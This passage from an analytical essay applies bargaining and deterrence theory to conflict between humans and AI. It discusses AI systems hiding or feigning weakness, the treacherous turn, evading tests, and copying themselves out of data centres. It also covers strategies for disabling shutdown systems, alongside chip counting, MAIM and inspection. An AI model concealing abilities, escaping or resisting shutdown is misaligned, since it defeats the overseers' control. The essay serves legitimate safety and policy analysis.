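The existence of a bargaining range is the result least sensitive to the model's assumptions. Fearon shows that a range also exists when the sides are risk-averse, since they have even more reason to avoid the gamble of war. There can be no range if a side enjoys risk, or if the thing in dispute cannot be divided. An off switch looks hard to divide, because humans either can shut the AI down or can't. Fearon's general reply to the problem of indivisibility is that disputes usually involve several issues, so one side can concede on one and gain on another, though he accepts that such trades are often difficult in practice.

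The imperfect-test result is much more fragile. After a "weak" result, humans who make the low offer have a 63 percent chance of ending up with 0.9 and a 37 percent chance of −0.1. The average, 0.53, is barely better than the certain 0.5, which even slightly cautious people might prefer. There is similar evidence about states. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who found that states averse to ambiguity opt out of war when its outcome is uncertain.

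A cautious AI would be less willing to attack defences it couldn't assess. But nobody knows how a future AI would treat risk. If its goal required nearly all of the disputed resources, holding 0.3 of them might be worth almost nothing to it, and it would accept poor odds for a chance at everything. It might then attack even if it was unsure about the defences or knew they were strong.

Rationality matters most for the claim that an inventory makes real strength credible, because the AI has to act on what it finds. Mythos 5 did not do this when it had extra signs that the internet was real, and it made malicious uploads at almost the same rate. An AI that behaved this way in a conflict could have a complete inventory of human defences and still attack them.

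The assumption that each side acts as one is doubtful for both. Humans do not make offers as a single group, and one company or government might gamble on behalf of everyone else. If the AI side consisted of many copies and some could attack without the others' agreement, a deal with the majority would not guarantee peace.

Example A also allows humans only one offer. The chance to raise it after a refusal would not necessarily prevent a war, because a weak AI that expected a better second offer would refuse 0.1, just as a strong AI would. Humans would learn nothing from the refusal unless refusing harmed a weak AI enough that it would rather take 0.1.

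Finally, both examples assume the AI's strength stays the same while the two sides decide. If it is growing, humans have to consider both what the AI would accept today and what it could demand next year.

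## Hiding strength and striking early

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth in response to an American nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals this only after a rogue American general has ordered an attack, and Dr. Strangelove points out that the machine is useless if nobody knows about it. The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, treat the joke as a serious point about deterrence. A secret machine could still retaliate, but it could not discourage an attack.

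Nuclear states therefore have good reason to show their strength, and they usually lose little by doing so, because a missile flies just as well after the enemy has seen it. Appearances can still mislead. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships looked more formidable than the superior American ships because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, while the American ships kept their missiles inside the hull.

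### Weapons that stop working once revealed

Some weapons depend on a weakness that the opponent could fix. Green and Long's examples include methods that the United States allegedly developed for disabling North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korean engineers learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, they could repair them, and the United States would have neither a weapon nor a deterrent. Similarly, EUNPDC's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) describes reporting a software flaw to its maker as a kind of disarmament, because the flaw is valuable to an attacker only while it stays secret.

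Green and Long (2020) found in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the opponent would struggle to counter it. In the 1960s the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines because it had few other sources of such good warning of a major war, and it thought Moscow could counter the tracking fairly easily. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay close to home, protected by its other forces.

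By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. Long explained the change in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. American officials had become confident that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet submarines, however much it knew about the tracking, and they wanted Moscow to see how far behind it was.

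A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. As of 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks suggests a similar approach to cyberattacks, in which a state gives away one method so that its opponent believes it has others.

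Disclosure doesn't always destroy an advantage quickly. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, points out that many organisations take months or years to repair a known flaw. He cites a study of 5.2 million attempted attacks, in which 66 percent of the exploits used flaws at least five years old. A hacker who revealed a flaw during a crisis might therefore still be able to use it against many targets. But the best-protected organisations would repair it first, and they are probably the ones that matter most in a conflict.

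An AI under its developers' control would be in a weaker position than the hacker. If it found a way to copy itself out of a data centre and demonstrated it to win a concession, its developers could close the route, disconnect the machine and retrain the model. By Green and Long's reasoning, the AI should hide the route if it has no other and the developers could easily close it. It has less reason to hide an ability that nobody could take away. An AI that had already copied itself to computers beyond its developers' reach would lose much less by showing its strength, and might start making threats it had previously withheld.

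### Pretending to be weak

In the autumn of 1950, American leaders deciding whether to advance into North Korea looked for signs that China would intervene. China had not sent large forces across the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, so the Americans judged the risk negligible. In late November their commanders still thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops faced over 440,000 soldiers under United Nations command, but more than 300,000 Chinese troops had crossed the border. They hid by day, and any unit that had to march in daylight stood still when an aircraft appeared. Their counterattack defeated the American-led offensive.

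China's secrecy is puzzling if it wanted to keep the Americans away, because a visible army might have stopped them. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains it by two conflicting aims. A strong side wants its opponent to believe in its strength while they are bargaining, but if war comes anyway, it would rather have been underestimated. China's troops were very vulnerable to American air power, so if China had revealed them and deterrence had failed, they could have been destroyed. Slantchev disagrees both with historians who think China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, and with those who think China wanted to fight.

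His model adds one step to the bargaining described earlier, because the opponent can make extra preparations before fighting. The numbers below are illustrative, with an AI in China's place:

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if humans are unprepared | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance of winning if humans have prepared | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The AI makes a demand, which humans either accept or answer with war. A war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and preparing for one lowers humans' payoff by 0.15. Preparation reduces a strong AI's chance of winning by 0.3 but a weak one's by only 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if humans put the probability that the AI is strong above 0.4.

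A strong AI can be open about its strength and demand 0.65, the most that humans would concede to it. Humans have to reject this demand some of the time, or weak AIs would make it too. In equilibrium they reject it about 43 percent of the time and fight a war they have prepared for. That war is worth only 0.3 to the AI, so its average payoff from the open demand is 0.5. It can get the same 0.5 without risk by making a weak AI's demand, which humans accept. If weak and strong AIs are equally common, a strong one poses as weak two-thirds of the time. The model has other equilibria, but Slantchev gives several reasons for preferring this one.

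When a strong AI poses as weak and humans accept its modest demand, the pretence keeps the peace, and humans never find out how strong the AI was. The pretence becomes dangerous when the AI would do better by fighting prepared humans than by accepting modest terms. The AI then poses as weak only if there is some chance that humans will refuse its demand and fight unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

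A strong AI pretends to be weak less often when preparing is less of a burden on humans. If preparing lowers the humans' payoff by 0.10 instead of 0.15, they will prepare once they think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is strong, and a strong AI will pose as weak only a quarter of the time. The AI also pretends less often if it has more to gain from surprise. When its chance of success against unprepared humans rises from 0.7 to 0.8, it pretends in 40 percent of cases instead of 67 percent, because humans who could lose more will prepare even when they think a strong AI is less likely.

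These results depend on the assumption that humans can prepare after bargaining fails. That assumption is reasonable for an army that can call up reserves, but less so for people who would have to replace insecure software across a whole power grid. They would need to start before the AI made any demands, and an AI might make no demands either because it is weak or because it is waiting.

### The treacherous turn

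The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves cooperatively while it is weak, then attacks without warning once it is strong enough. He called this a treacherous turn. His account can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The AI has lasting goals that conflict with those of its developers.
2. While it is weak, the developers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, and they would do so if they discovered these goals or certain dangerous abilities.
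3. The AI understands this and can avoid alarming them.
4. It expects to become strong enough to resist them, with its goals intact.
5. It expects to gain more by waiting than by bargaining or acting now.

If all five are true, the AI does best to cooperate until nobody can stop it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends this reasoning by arguing that an AI would defeat its own purposes if it revealed conflicting goals while humans still controlled it. It compares an AI that hides its goals to the daughters in *King Lear* who flatter their father until he has given them his kingdom.

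The turn could also happen without any deception. According to the AI Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn*, an agent may cooperate at first because it gains from trade, and stop when it can get more by force. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that Bostrom's definition doesn't require the early good behaviour to be part of a plan. Even a perfect lie detector would miss the danger in early tests, because such an AI would not yet be hiding anything.

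The argument is mainly about hiding goals rather than strength. Developers give useful models more work and computing power and replace disappointing ones. An AI that wanted influence might therefore show most of its skills and hide only the alarming ones, such as the ability to disable a monitor. That would help testers a little, because they could focus on a short list of abilities instead of suspecting every low score.

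One objection is that the AI would have to keep up the concealment for a long time. If each test had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, its chance of getting through 100 tests undetected would be only about 13 percent. But the tests may not be independent, because a model that has learned a reliable way to recognise one kind of test could stay hidden through every test of that kind.

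The AI's goals would also have to survive changes to the model. If each new version had a 30 percent chance of losing them, they would have only a 17 percent chance of surviving five versions. An AI that understood this might act early and fail, which would warn everyone, or it might try to bargain while it still could. The objection is weaker if the AI expects its successors to share its goals, perhaps because the developers train them in much the same way.

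A further difficulty for the argument is that an AI can't get a concession in return for not using its strength unless it convinces people that it has that strength. The fifth premise therefore depends partly on how humans would respond to a disclosure. The AI would gain nothing by revealing an ability that humans would then remove, but it could gain if they sometimes kept their side of a deal. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from peace. These rights might also give them a reason to reveal what they can do.

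A hidden ability may also work less well than its owner expects. Holmes makes this point about secret weapons, whose crews never get to practise with them in realistic conditions. An AI could practise on copies of its target's software, but it could not rehearse against alert human defenders without risking exposure. Defenders might also fix a software flaw that the AI was saving for later, as many did with flaws in PHP.

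There is little direct experimental evidence about the treacherous turn. Evaluators in TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, tried to produce one by rewarding simple game-playing agents for it. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no agent learned the behaviour naturally, though the evaluators could easily create something similar by tampering with the training data or having the agent imitate examples. The agents' failure to learn it naturally is slight evidence against the idea that training readily produces such turns, but these agents were too simple to reveal much about a system that can reason about its developers.

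### How much warning there would be

A cautious defender wants to know how quickly an opponent could become much stronger. When New START expired in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists estimated what the United States could add to its deployed nuclear forces:

| Force | How it could grow | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Load bombs and cruise missiles from storage | Up to about 800 weapons | Days or weeks for those stored at the bomber bases |
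| Submarines | Put more warheads on the missiles | About 400 to 500 warheads, realistically | Many months |
| Land missiles | Put three warheads on about half the missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to about 400 warheads | Several years for the silos |

The federation doesn't separately estimate how long it would take to add warheads to land missiles already in their silos, but expects it to take longer than reloading the submarines. Each submarine has to return to port for its extra warheads, so the navy would have to reload them in turn. Russia could probably add about 400 warheads to its land missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers relatively quickly.

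Nuclear breakout is therefore not always slow, but the fastest method uses bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Extra warheads on submarines or land-based missiles would be more useful for destroying silos but would take longer to install. Even with those warheads in place, the other side's submarines at sea could retaliate.

An AI system can become more capable in several ways, and some are much faster:

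- Further training may take days for a narrow skill or months for a new model.
- A better tool can help as soon as someone connects it.
- More running time, or more copies working together, can help immediately if the hardware is available.

The data centre may look the same from outside as its AI improves. If the task length that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than fourfold in eight months, while the navy might still be reloading its submarines. However, the ability to complete longer tasks is not the same as military strength, and an attack might depend on something that had not improved.

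The developers would have much better warning than an outsider, because they start the training runs, connect the tools and decide how many copies to run, and can keep records of all this. The model's capabilities could still grow unexpectedly if a training run taught it more than their tests revealed, or if it obtained tools or computing time without their knowledge. Test results could also go out of date quickly, because someone could give the model a better tool the same day.

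### Why expected growth can cause a war

The danger described so far comes from not knowing how strong the AI is now. Goldstein argues that a shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything, because the side falling behind cannot trust the rising side to keep a bargain once it is stronger.

Suppose that humans and an AI have something worth 1 to divide this year and something else worth 1 to divide next year. A war this year would settle both disputes, and humans would lose a tenth of the value at stake by fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.8 next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 1.4 (0.8 × 2, minus 0.2). If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most all of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year it could leave them with 0.1, because they could expect no more than that from a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to humans,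 so they attack.

The AI would like to prevent this by promising a larger share next year, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.4, peace could be worth up to 1.5 to humans, and the two sides could reach a deal. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, which makes sudden jumps the most dangerous. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks leaders treat a rapid shift as a sign of how far behind they will end up. A rapid shift also leaves them less time to find allies or build their own strength.

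Goldstein expects large shifts in AI power for three reasons. Scaling laws show that models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also help build better AI systems, so each improvement speeds up the next.

The scaling laws are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they forecast how accurately a model predicts text, which doesn't translate directly into a chance of winning a war. Some sudden jumps in test results come from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it about 90 percent of the time. If the task were an attack that needed all ten steps, a defender would face the same jump in the attack's chance of success,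 even though a tester might dismiss it as a product of the scoring.

Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker, and humans who allowed it to improve itself would make it stronger. Either side might then use its new advantage to demand more. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Such limits could reduce the fear of a sudden shift in power, but only if people could tell whether the AI was obeying them.

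### Acting on a suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014) note in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, which its rivals might be able to punish. If rivals are certain to see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it, and there is peace. If they might miss it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern.

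The same reasoning can be applied to an AI that may be growing stronger in secret. Suppose that acting early, by shutting it down or retraining it, costs humans 0.15 whether or not the suspicion was correct. If they do nothing and the AI is growing, they lose 0.4. Early action always works, and doing nothing is free if the AI is harmless. Humans should then act if

probability of hidden growth × 0.4 > 0.15

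which means a probability above 0.375. If they start with a probability of 0.3, they do nothing, and their average loss is 0.12.

Now give them a test that detects hidden growth in 60 percent of the systems where it is happening and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of the harmless ones. The results for 100 systems would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing in secret | 18 | 12 | 30 |
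| Harmless | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

After an alarm, the probability of hidden growth is 18 out of 32, or about 56 percent, so humans act. Without an alarm, it is about 18 percent, so they don't. About 44 percent of their interventions hit a harmless system, and they miss 12 of the 30 dangerous ones. The test is still worth using because it reduces their average loss from 0.12 to 0.096.

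They could wait for a second alarm from an independent test before acting. They would then hit about 3 harmless systems instead of 14, but miss about 19 dangerous ones instead of 12. The average loss would be almost the same, at 0.097. The choice would depend mostly on things the example leaves out, such as how much the owners and users of a harmless system would suffer, or whether people would ignore later alarms after several mistakes.

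An AI that hid its growth well could make the test useless. If the detection rate fell below 28 percent while false alarms stayed at 20 percent, an alarm would no longer raise the probability above 0.375, and humans would have no reason to act on it. They would also need stronger evidence if early action might fail. With a 60 percent chance of success, they should act only if the probability is above 0.625, so an alarm from the original test would not be enough.

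A less damaging response has the opposite effect. If humans could pause a system at a loss of only 0.05, they would do so whenever the probability of hidden growth was above 0.125. In this example, they would pause all 100 systems, including those that raised no alarm, even though 70 would be harmless. This might be sensible if the pause was short and nobody depended on the systems, but pausing a hospital's AI could cause a loss far greater than 0.05.

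False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an AI that has held back can still be punished. If the original test never raised a false alarm, an AI that grew in secret would have a 60 percent chance of being punished and one that held back would have none. A penalty greater than two-thirds of what the AI would gain from undetected growth would then deter it. With false alarms at 20 percent, an AI that holds back has a 20 percent chance of being punished, so the penalty has to be greater than the entire gain.

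## What could be counted or disclosed instead

Treaty negotiators could not count warheads, so they counted launchers and agreed on how many warheads to attribute to each. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. That many chips need a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, and much of this is visible from above.

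### Counting chips from orbit

The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres describes three features that distinguish them from warehouses in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so roughly how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit.

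The analysts then divide the power by the amount each chip uses. If the computers at a site draw 100 megawatts, and each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.74 kilowatts, the site holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Here, that would mean between 41,000 and 80,000 chips. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for the 10 to 25 Soviet launchers that American agencies estimated in 1961. But the analysts often have to infer the type of chip from who owns the site, which adds uncertainty.

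They have also made mistakes. They once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

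Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs disappear as a site shrinks. It measures size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power needed | What an observer would see from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
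| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Even larger sites are hard to find when they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be hard to hide. Satellites also reveal little about what the chips are doing, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

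Counting chips as they leave the factory may be easier, as American inspectors did with Russian mobile missiles. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is at least ten times as many chips as a leading model needs for training.

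### Why the conversion drifts

Under SALT II, a missile counted as carrying several warheads if its type had ever flown with them, and that rule could stand for years. A similar rule for AI would have to specify how capable a model a given number of chips could produce. That estimate would change as researchers found better training methods, and experts disagree about what it should be at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs using more than a set number of calculations. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

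Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

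These figures measure the price of getting answers from a finished model, not the computing needed to train it. Prices also fall because chips improve or companies charge less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using ten to a hundred times more computing in training. The price of an ability can therefore fall while the computing used to train it rises.

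Even the fall in price depends on how people measure it. Zhu (2026) tracked advertised prices for 3,208 models in *The Price of Intelligence* and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text as they reason. An AI trying to run as many copies of itself as possible would face the same trade-off, since copies that reason for longer need more computing time.

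Estimates of how fast the training requirement falls differ even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases the figure in its title on the models that used the least computing power to reach each level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

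The difference matters a great deal for anyone relying on a chip count. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that the training time stays the same:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 |

At the slowest of these rates, satellites could reliably find the training site for about two years. At the fastest, it would fall below 10,000 chips in about seven months. But small sites may benefit less than the table suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, in which all but about 2.6-fold came from improvements that depend on scale. If that pattern continues, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would gain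 much less from new methods than a large company would.

Training sites also reveal little about where a finished model is running. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The files for the largest openly available models are about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary external drive. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Counting chips can still put an upper limit on how many copies could run at once, which matters if an attack needs thousands of them.

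Nitze's standard requires detecting a significant change early enough to respond, and a hardware count works well for new construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in just under two years. Satellites can spot the cleared ground, which gives about as much warning as American analysts expected from a simple Soviet missile complex. A better training method gives no such warning, because developers can use it in data centres that have already been counted.

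### States watching each other's AI

Governments would face similar problems judging how close a rival was to building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

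"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious responses. A rival might start by spying, then secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site or threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit the damage, states would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running consumer services.

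MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends more on observation than nuclear retaliation did. A country retaliating after a nuclear attack only needs to recognise that the attack has happened, whereas a country that wants to stop an AI project before it succeeds has to know how close the project is.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why that observation might fail:

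- Chips, computing capacity and data centres are poor proxies for progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and governments can act.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, work on advanced AI, so there is too much to watch.
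- Spying could itself provoke a conflict, especially since a spy sent to assess a rival's progress could also steal the research.

Arnold worries that American officials might order an attack after seeing China stockpile chips that were only for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new design that put China far ahead.

MIRI, where Barnett works, objected to the thresholds. Hendrycks had suggested that states treat thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as grounds for sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this would be about as late as anyone could react. Developers could also approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, and even they cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know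 when to carry it out. MIRI prefers earlier thresholds based on chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, which rivals could monitor more easily, though these would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to several critics, including Arnold. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They note that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, enough time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to nuclear retaliation without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

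The first point is fair if the alternative to MAIM is an unrestrained race, but it does not help anyone see what a rival's AI can do. The cyberattack example is less convincing. Americans would notice if their power grid went down, and the only doubt would be how their government would respond, but a rival may not know anything has happened in a secret AI project. MIRI's earlier thresholds deal with that problem better, though changes in training methods would gradually weaken them.

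This debate is about states monitoring each other, and only part of it applies to humans monitoring an AI. The developers of an AI system do not need spies to count the chips it is using, so Arnold's fourth problem largely disappears while the system stays on their computers. His first two remain, because a chip count is a poor measure of skill and the system could improve quickly. The third would become serious if the AI copied itself to many places. A government threatened with sabotage can cancel its project, but an AI does not usually decide whether its developers train it further, so humans would have to make the threat depend on something the AI does control, such as whether it attacks them.

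### Limits on growth

Goldstein's proposed limit on how fast AI capabilities grow would give humans more time to react. Levy, whom Goldstein cites on preventive war, argued that a declining state has much less reason to attack early if its rival's potential for growth is limited, particularly if the rival is unlikely to overtake it. A firm ceiling on AI capabilities, below the point where an AI could defeat humans, might therefore do more for peace than slower growth with no ceiling.

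Either kind of limit needs something to measure. Computing power is the obvious choice, but a fixed amount of it produces better models each year. Suppose an agreement limited AI progress to what developers would achieve by doubling their computing power each year without improving their methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result threefold a year, developers would have to reduce their computing power by a third each year. If the true rate were 60-fold, they would have to reduce it by about 97 percent. Nobody knows the rate well enough to set such a limit confidently.

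Barnett suggests restricting research that makes AI generally more capable, as well as limiting training. Officials could track the researchers who do this work and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the best models, so a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. Monitoring researchers would work much less well once AI systems could do the research, which is also when Goldstein's proposed ban on AI systems improving other AI systems would matter most. Officials would probably notice a large illegal data centre in time to meet Nitze's standard, but they could entirely miss a discovery that made existing chips ten times more useful.

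### Evaluators inside the laboratory

With enough access, outside evaluators could see changes that satellites miss, such as a training run starting, a new tool being connected or a sudden increase in the number of copies of a model. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides some of this access, but access to transcripts may not be enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the investigators caught the model Cedar only after they could train it.

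Evaluators with that much access pose the same problem as weapons inspectors. A company may fear that they will leak its methods, and a government may fear that they will help a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect the code and report only whether the facility is following the rules. That might reassure a rival state, but humans assessing a hostile AI would have to be sure that the inspector was not helping it, so an inspector built from the same model would be a particularly poor choice.

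*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, describes simpler methods borrowed from nuclear inspections, including tamper-evident cameras and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. Evaluators would learn more about the hardware than about the model from these methods, but the methods would make it harder to train or run a second, untested model.

The main weakness of outside evaluation is that its results go out of date. MIRI points out that further training and better tools can extend a model's abilities even after competent testing. If evaluators came every three months and METR's task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, the task length would grow by almost 80 percent between visits. Evaluators who stayed in the laboratory could report a change on the day it happened, which would meet the timing part of Nitze's standard, but they would find it harder to tell whether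 the change was significant. For example, they might see someone give a model a new tool without knowing whether the model could now disable a power grid.

### Rewards for disclosure

An AI may discover one of its own abilities before any tester does, so humans could offer it a reward for disclosing the ability. The reward might be computing time for a project of its choice or a promise not to delete it. The AI would compare the reward with what it could gain by keeping the ability secret.

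Suppose a hidden ability would be worth 0.4 to the AI if it could keep it, and there is a one-in-four chance that testers will find and remove it. Keeping quiet is then worth 0.3 on average. If the AI thinks humans are 50 percent likely to keep a promise to reward disclosure, the reward has to be worth more than 0.6. If testers had a three-in-four chance of finding and removing the ability, keeping quiet would be worth 0.1, and a reward above 0.2 would be enough. Rewards would therefore work best alongside good tests, even if those tests missed some abilities.

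The promise would be hard to make credible, because once the AI had disclosed the ability, humans would have what they wanted. The contract rights Goldstein proposes could make such promises enforceable, if courts upheld those rights against the AI's developers. A record of kept promises might also help, since later models could learn from it how humans had treated earlier ones, though they would have to trust the record.

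The larger difficulty is that an AI can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but cannot prove it has no others. It might reveal a minor skill, collect the reward and keep a more dangerous one hidden. Like a successful test, a disclosure would raise humans' estimate of the least the AI could do, but it would not give an upper limit. Rewards might also encourage an AI to develop dangerous abilities so that it could be rewarded for disclosing them.

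An AI's disclosure of its abilities could warn humans earlier than any other method discussed here, but they could not count on receiving one. An AI that had decided to attack would be the least interested in the reward for disclosing. An AI that disclosed nothing might have nothing to report, might not know its own abilities, or might be waiting.

### Planning for the worst case

Humans could also follow McNamara and plan for the worst plausible case, here an AI much more capable than tests suggested. Barnett recommends a conservative approach because governments may not know when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI.

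Worst-case planning can waste a great deal of money. A planner who relied on the US Air Force's 1960 forecast, for example, would have prepared for many times more Soviet missiles than the agencies estimated a year later. It can also be dangerous. MIRI warns that deep uncertainty about AI could lead states to assume hostile intentions and take risks to avoid a disaster they think is coming. It is also harder to do for AI, because nobody has a good way to decide what the worst plausible case is. McNamara knew roughly how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but there is no comparable limit on how clever an attack an AI might invent.

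Defenders could avoid part of this problem by planning around the chips and electricity that any AI needs to run, however skilled it is. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every AI chip were in a monitored facility, operators could cut the power to all the chips in each facility from a single point, even if every subtler control had failed. For this to work against a hostile AI, the AI would have to be unable to reach the switch through a network, and the operators would have to be willing to use it.

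Several shutdown systems would be safer than one, but only if they could not all fail together. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of disabling each of three independent systems, it would have a 0.8 percent chance of disabling all three. If all three shared a software flaw that could disable them, the chance would still be 20 percent. An AI that could search millions of lines of code would be good at finding such flaws, so at least one system should work without software.

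The main weakness of this approach is that the AI could be running somewhere else. A copy on a few unmonitored chips would survive the shutdown, and satellites and factory records might not reveal it. Shutting down the known sites would still limit how many copies could run. A shutdown would also become harder to order as essential services came to depend on the same data centres, so those services would need backups that work without AI.

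Worst-case defences cannot meet Nitze's standard alone because they do not detect anything, but they can make it easier to meet by increasing how much an AI would have to improve before the change was significant. McNamara could tolerate errors in his estimate of Soviet forces because the United States had far more weapons on alert than it needed to retaliate. Similarly, if a shutdown would work against even a very skilled AI, humans could tolerate errors in their estimate of its skill. They would have to watch more closely for chips the shutdown could not reach, and a hardware count would help with that even if nobody could convert it into a measure of capability.
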